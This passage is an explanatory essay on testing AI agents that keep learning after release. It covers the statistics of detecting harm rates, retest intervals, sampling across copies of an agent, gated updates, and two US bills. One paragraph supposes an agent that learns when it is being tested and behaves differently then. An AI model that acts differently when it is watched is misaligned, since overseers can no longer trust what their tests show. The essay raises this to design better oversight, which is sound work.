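Small changes are much harder to detect. If the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, a test with 1,000 requests will produce one failure on average before the change and five after it. About one time in eight, the second test will show two failures or fewer, and the testers will probably conclude that nothing has changed. A test with 10,000 requests would be more reliable, but they would have to run all 10,000 each time they retested the system.

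An agent can also do harm between tests. Suppose it receives 20 malicious requests a day, its testers examine it once a week, and its refusal rate drops to 54% just after a test. By the next test, it will have failed to refuse about 64 of 140 malicious requests. Daily testing would reduce that to about nine. The right interval therefore depends on how fast the agent changes and how much damage one failure can do. Once a year might be enough for an agent that answers questions about train times, but no interval is short enough for one that could help build a biological weapon, because a single failure could be a catastrophe.

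If every user's copy has its own memory, testers have to assess a population of agents, each of which may have changed in a different way. If they examined 300 randomly chosen copies out of a million and found them all safe, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the copies were unsafe. That could still leave almost 10,000 unsafe copies, and the testers wouldn't know which ones they were.

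Testing an agent can change it. If an agent remembers being asked for malicious code every Monday morning, it may learn to behave differently on Mondays. Testers should therefore copy the agent's complete state, test the copy and then delete it, so that the original never learns what the tests are like. This is easy to do with software.

No number of tests can show that an agent will remain safe after new experiences. To say anything about its future safety, testers would need to know what kinds of experience it will have and how it responds to them. They could learn something by giving copies of the agent many different simulated months of work, some with hostile users, and then testing each copy. If all the copies stayed safe, that would be good evidence that the agent would stay safe through similar months, but much weaker evidence about an agent that had also learned to change its own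 code.

A stricter approach is to test each change before it takes effect. The agent keeps its new notes, tools or weights in a separate copy, which replaces the old version only if it passes, so the agent in use has always been tested, like a series of frozen models. This loses some of the benefit of learning, because a lesson from Monday morning might not be available until Tuesday. It also requires fast tests, and a careful safety evaluation can take weeks, far longer than an update to Cursor Tab takes. AISI warns of a similar problem when AI helps to build its successors, since progress could become too fast for people to measure what the new systems can do and test their safeguards.

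Neither US bill ties the frequency of testing to how much a system changes. S. 2938 would require developers to join the testing program, but it sets no schedule for retesting an agent that has learned something since its release. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the new department would monitor advanced systems throughout their existence, which would at least allow for repeated tests. It would make more sense to use a system's capability to decide whether it needs approval, and its ability to update to decide how often it needs retesting. The adviser and the worker would then both need approval, but only the worker would need a new test every time its notes or tools changed.
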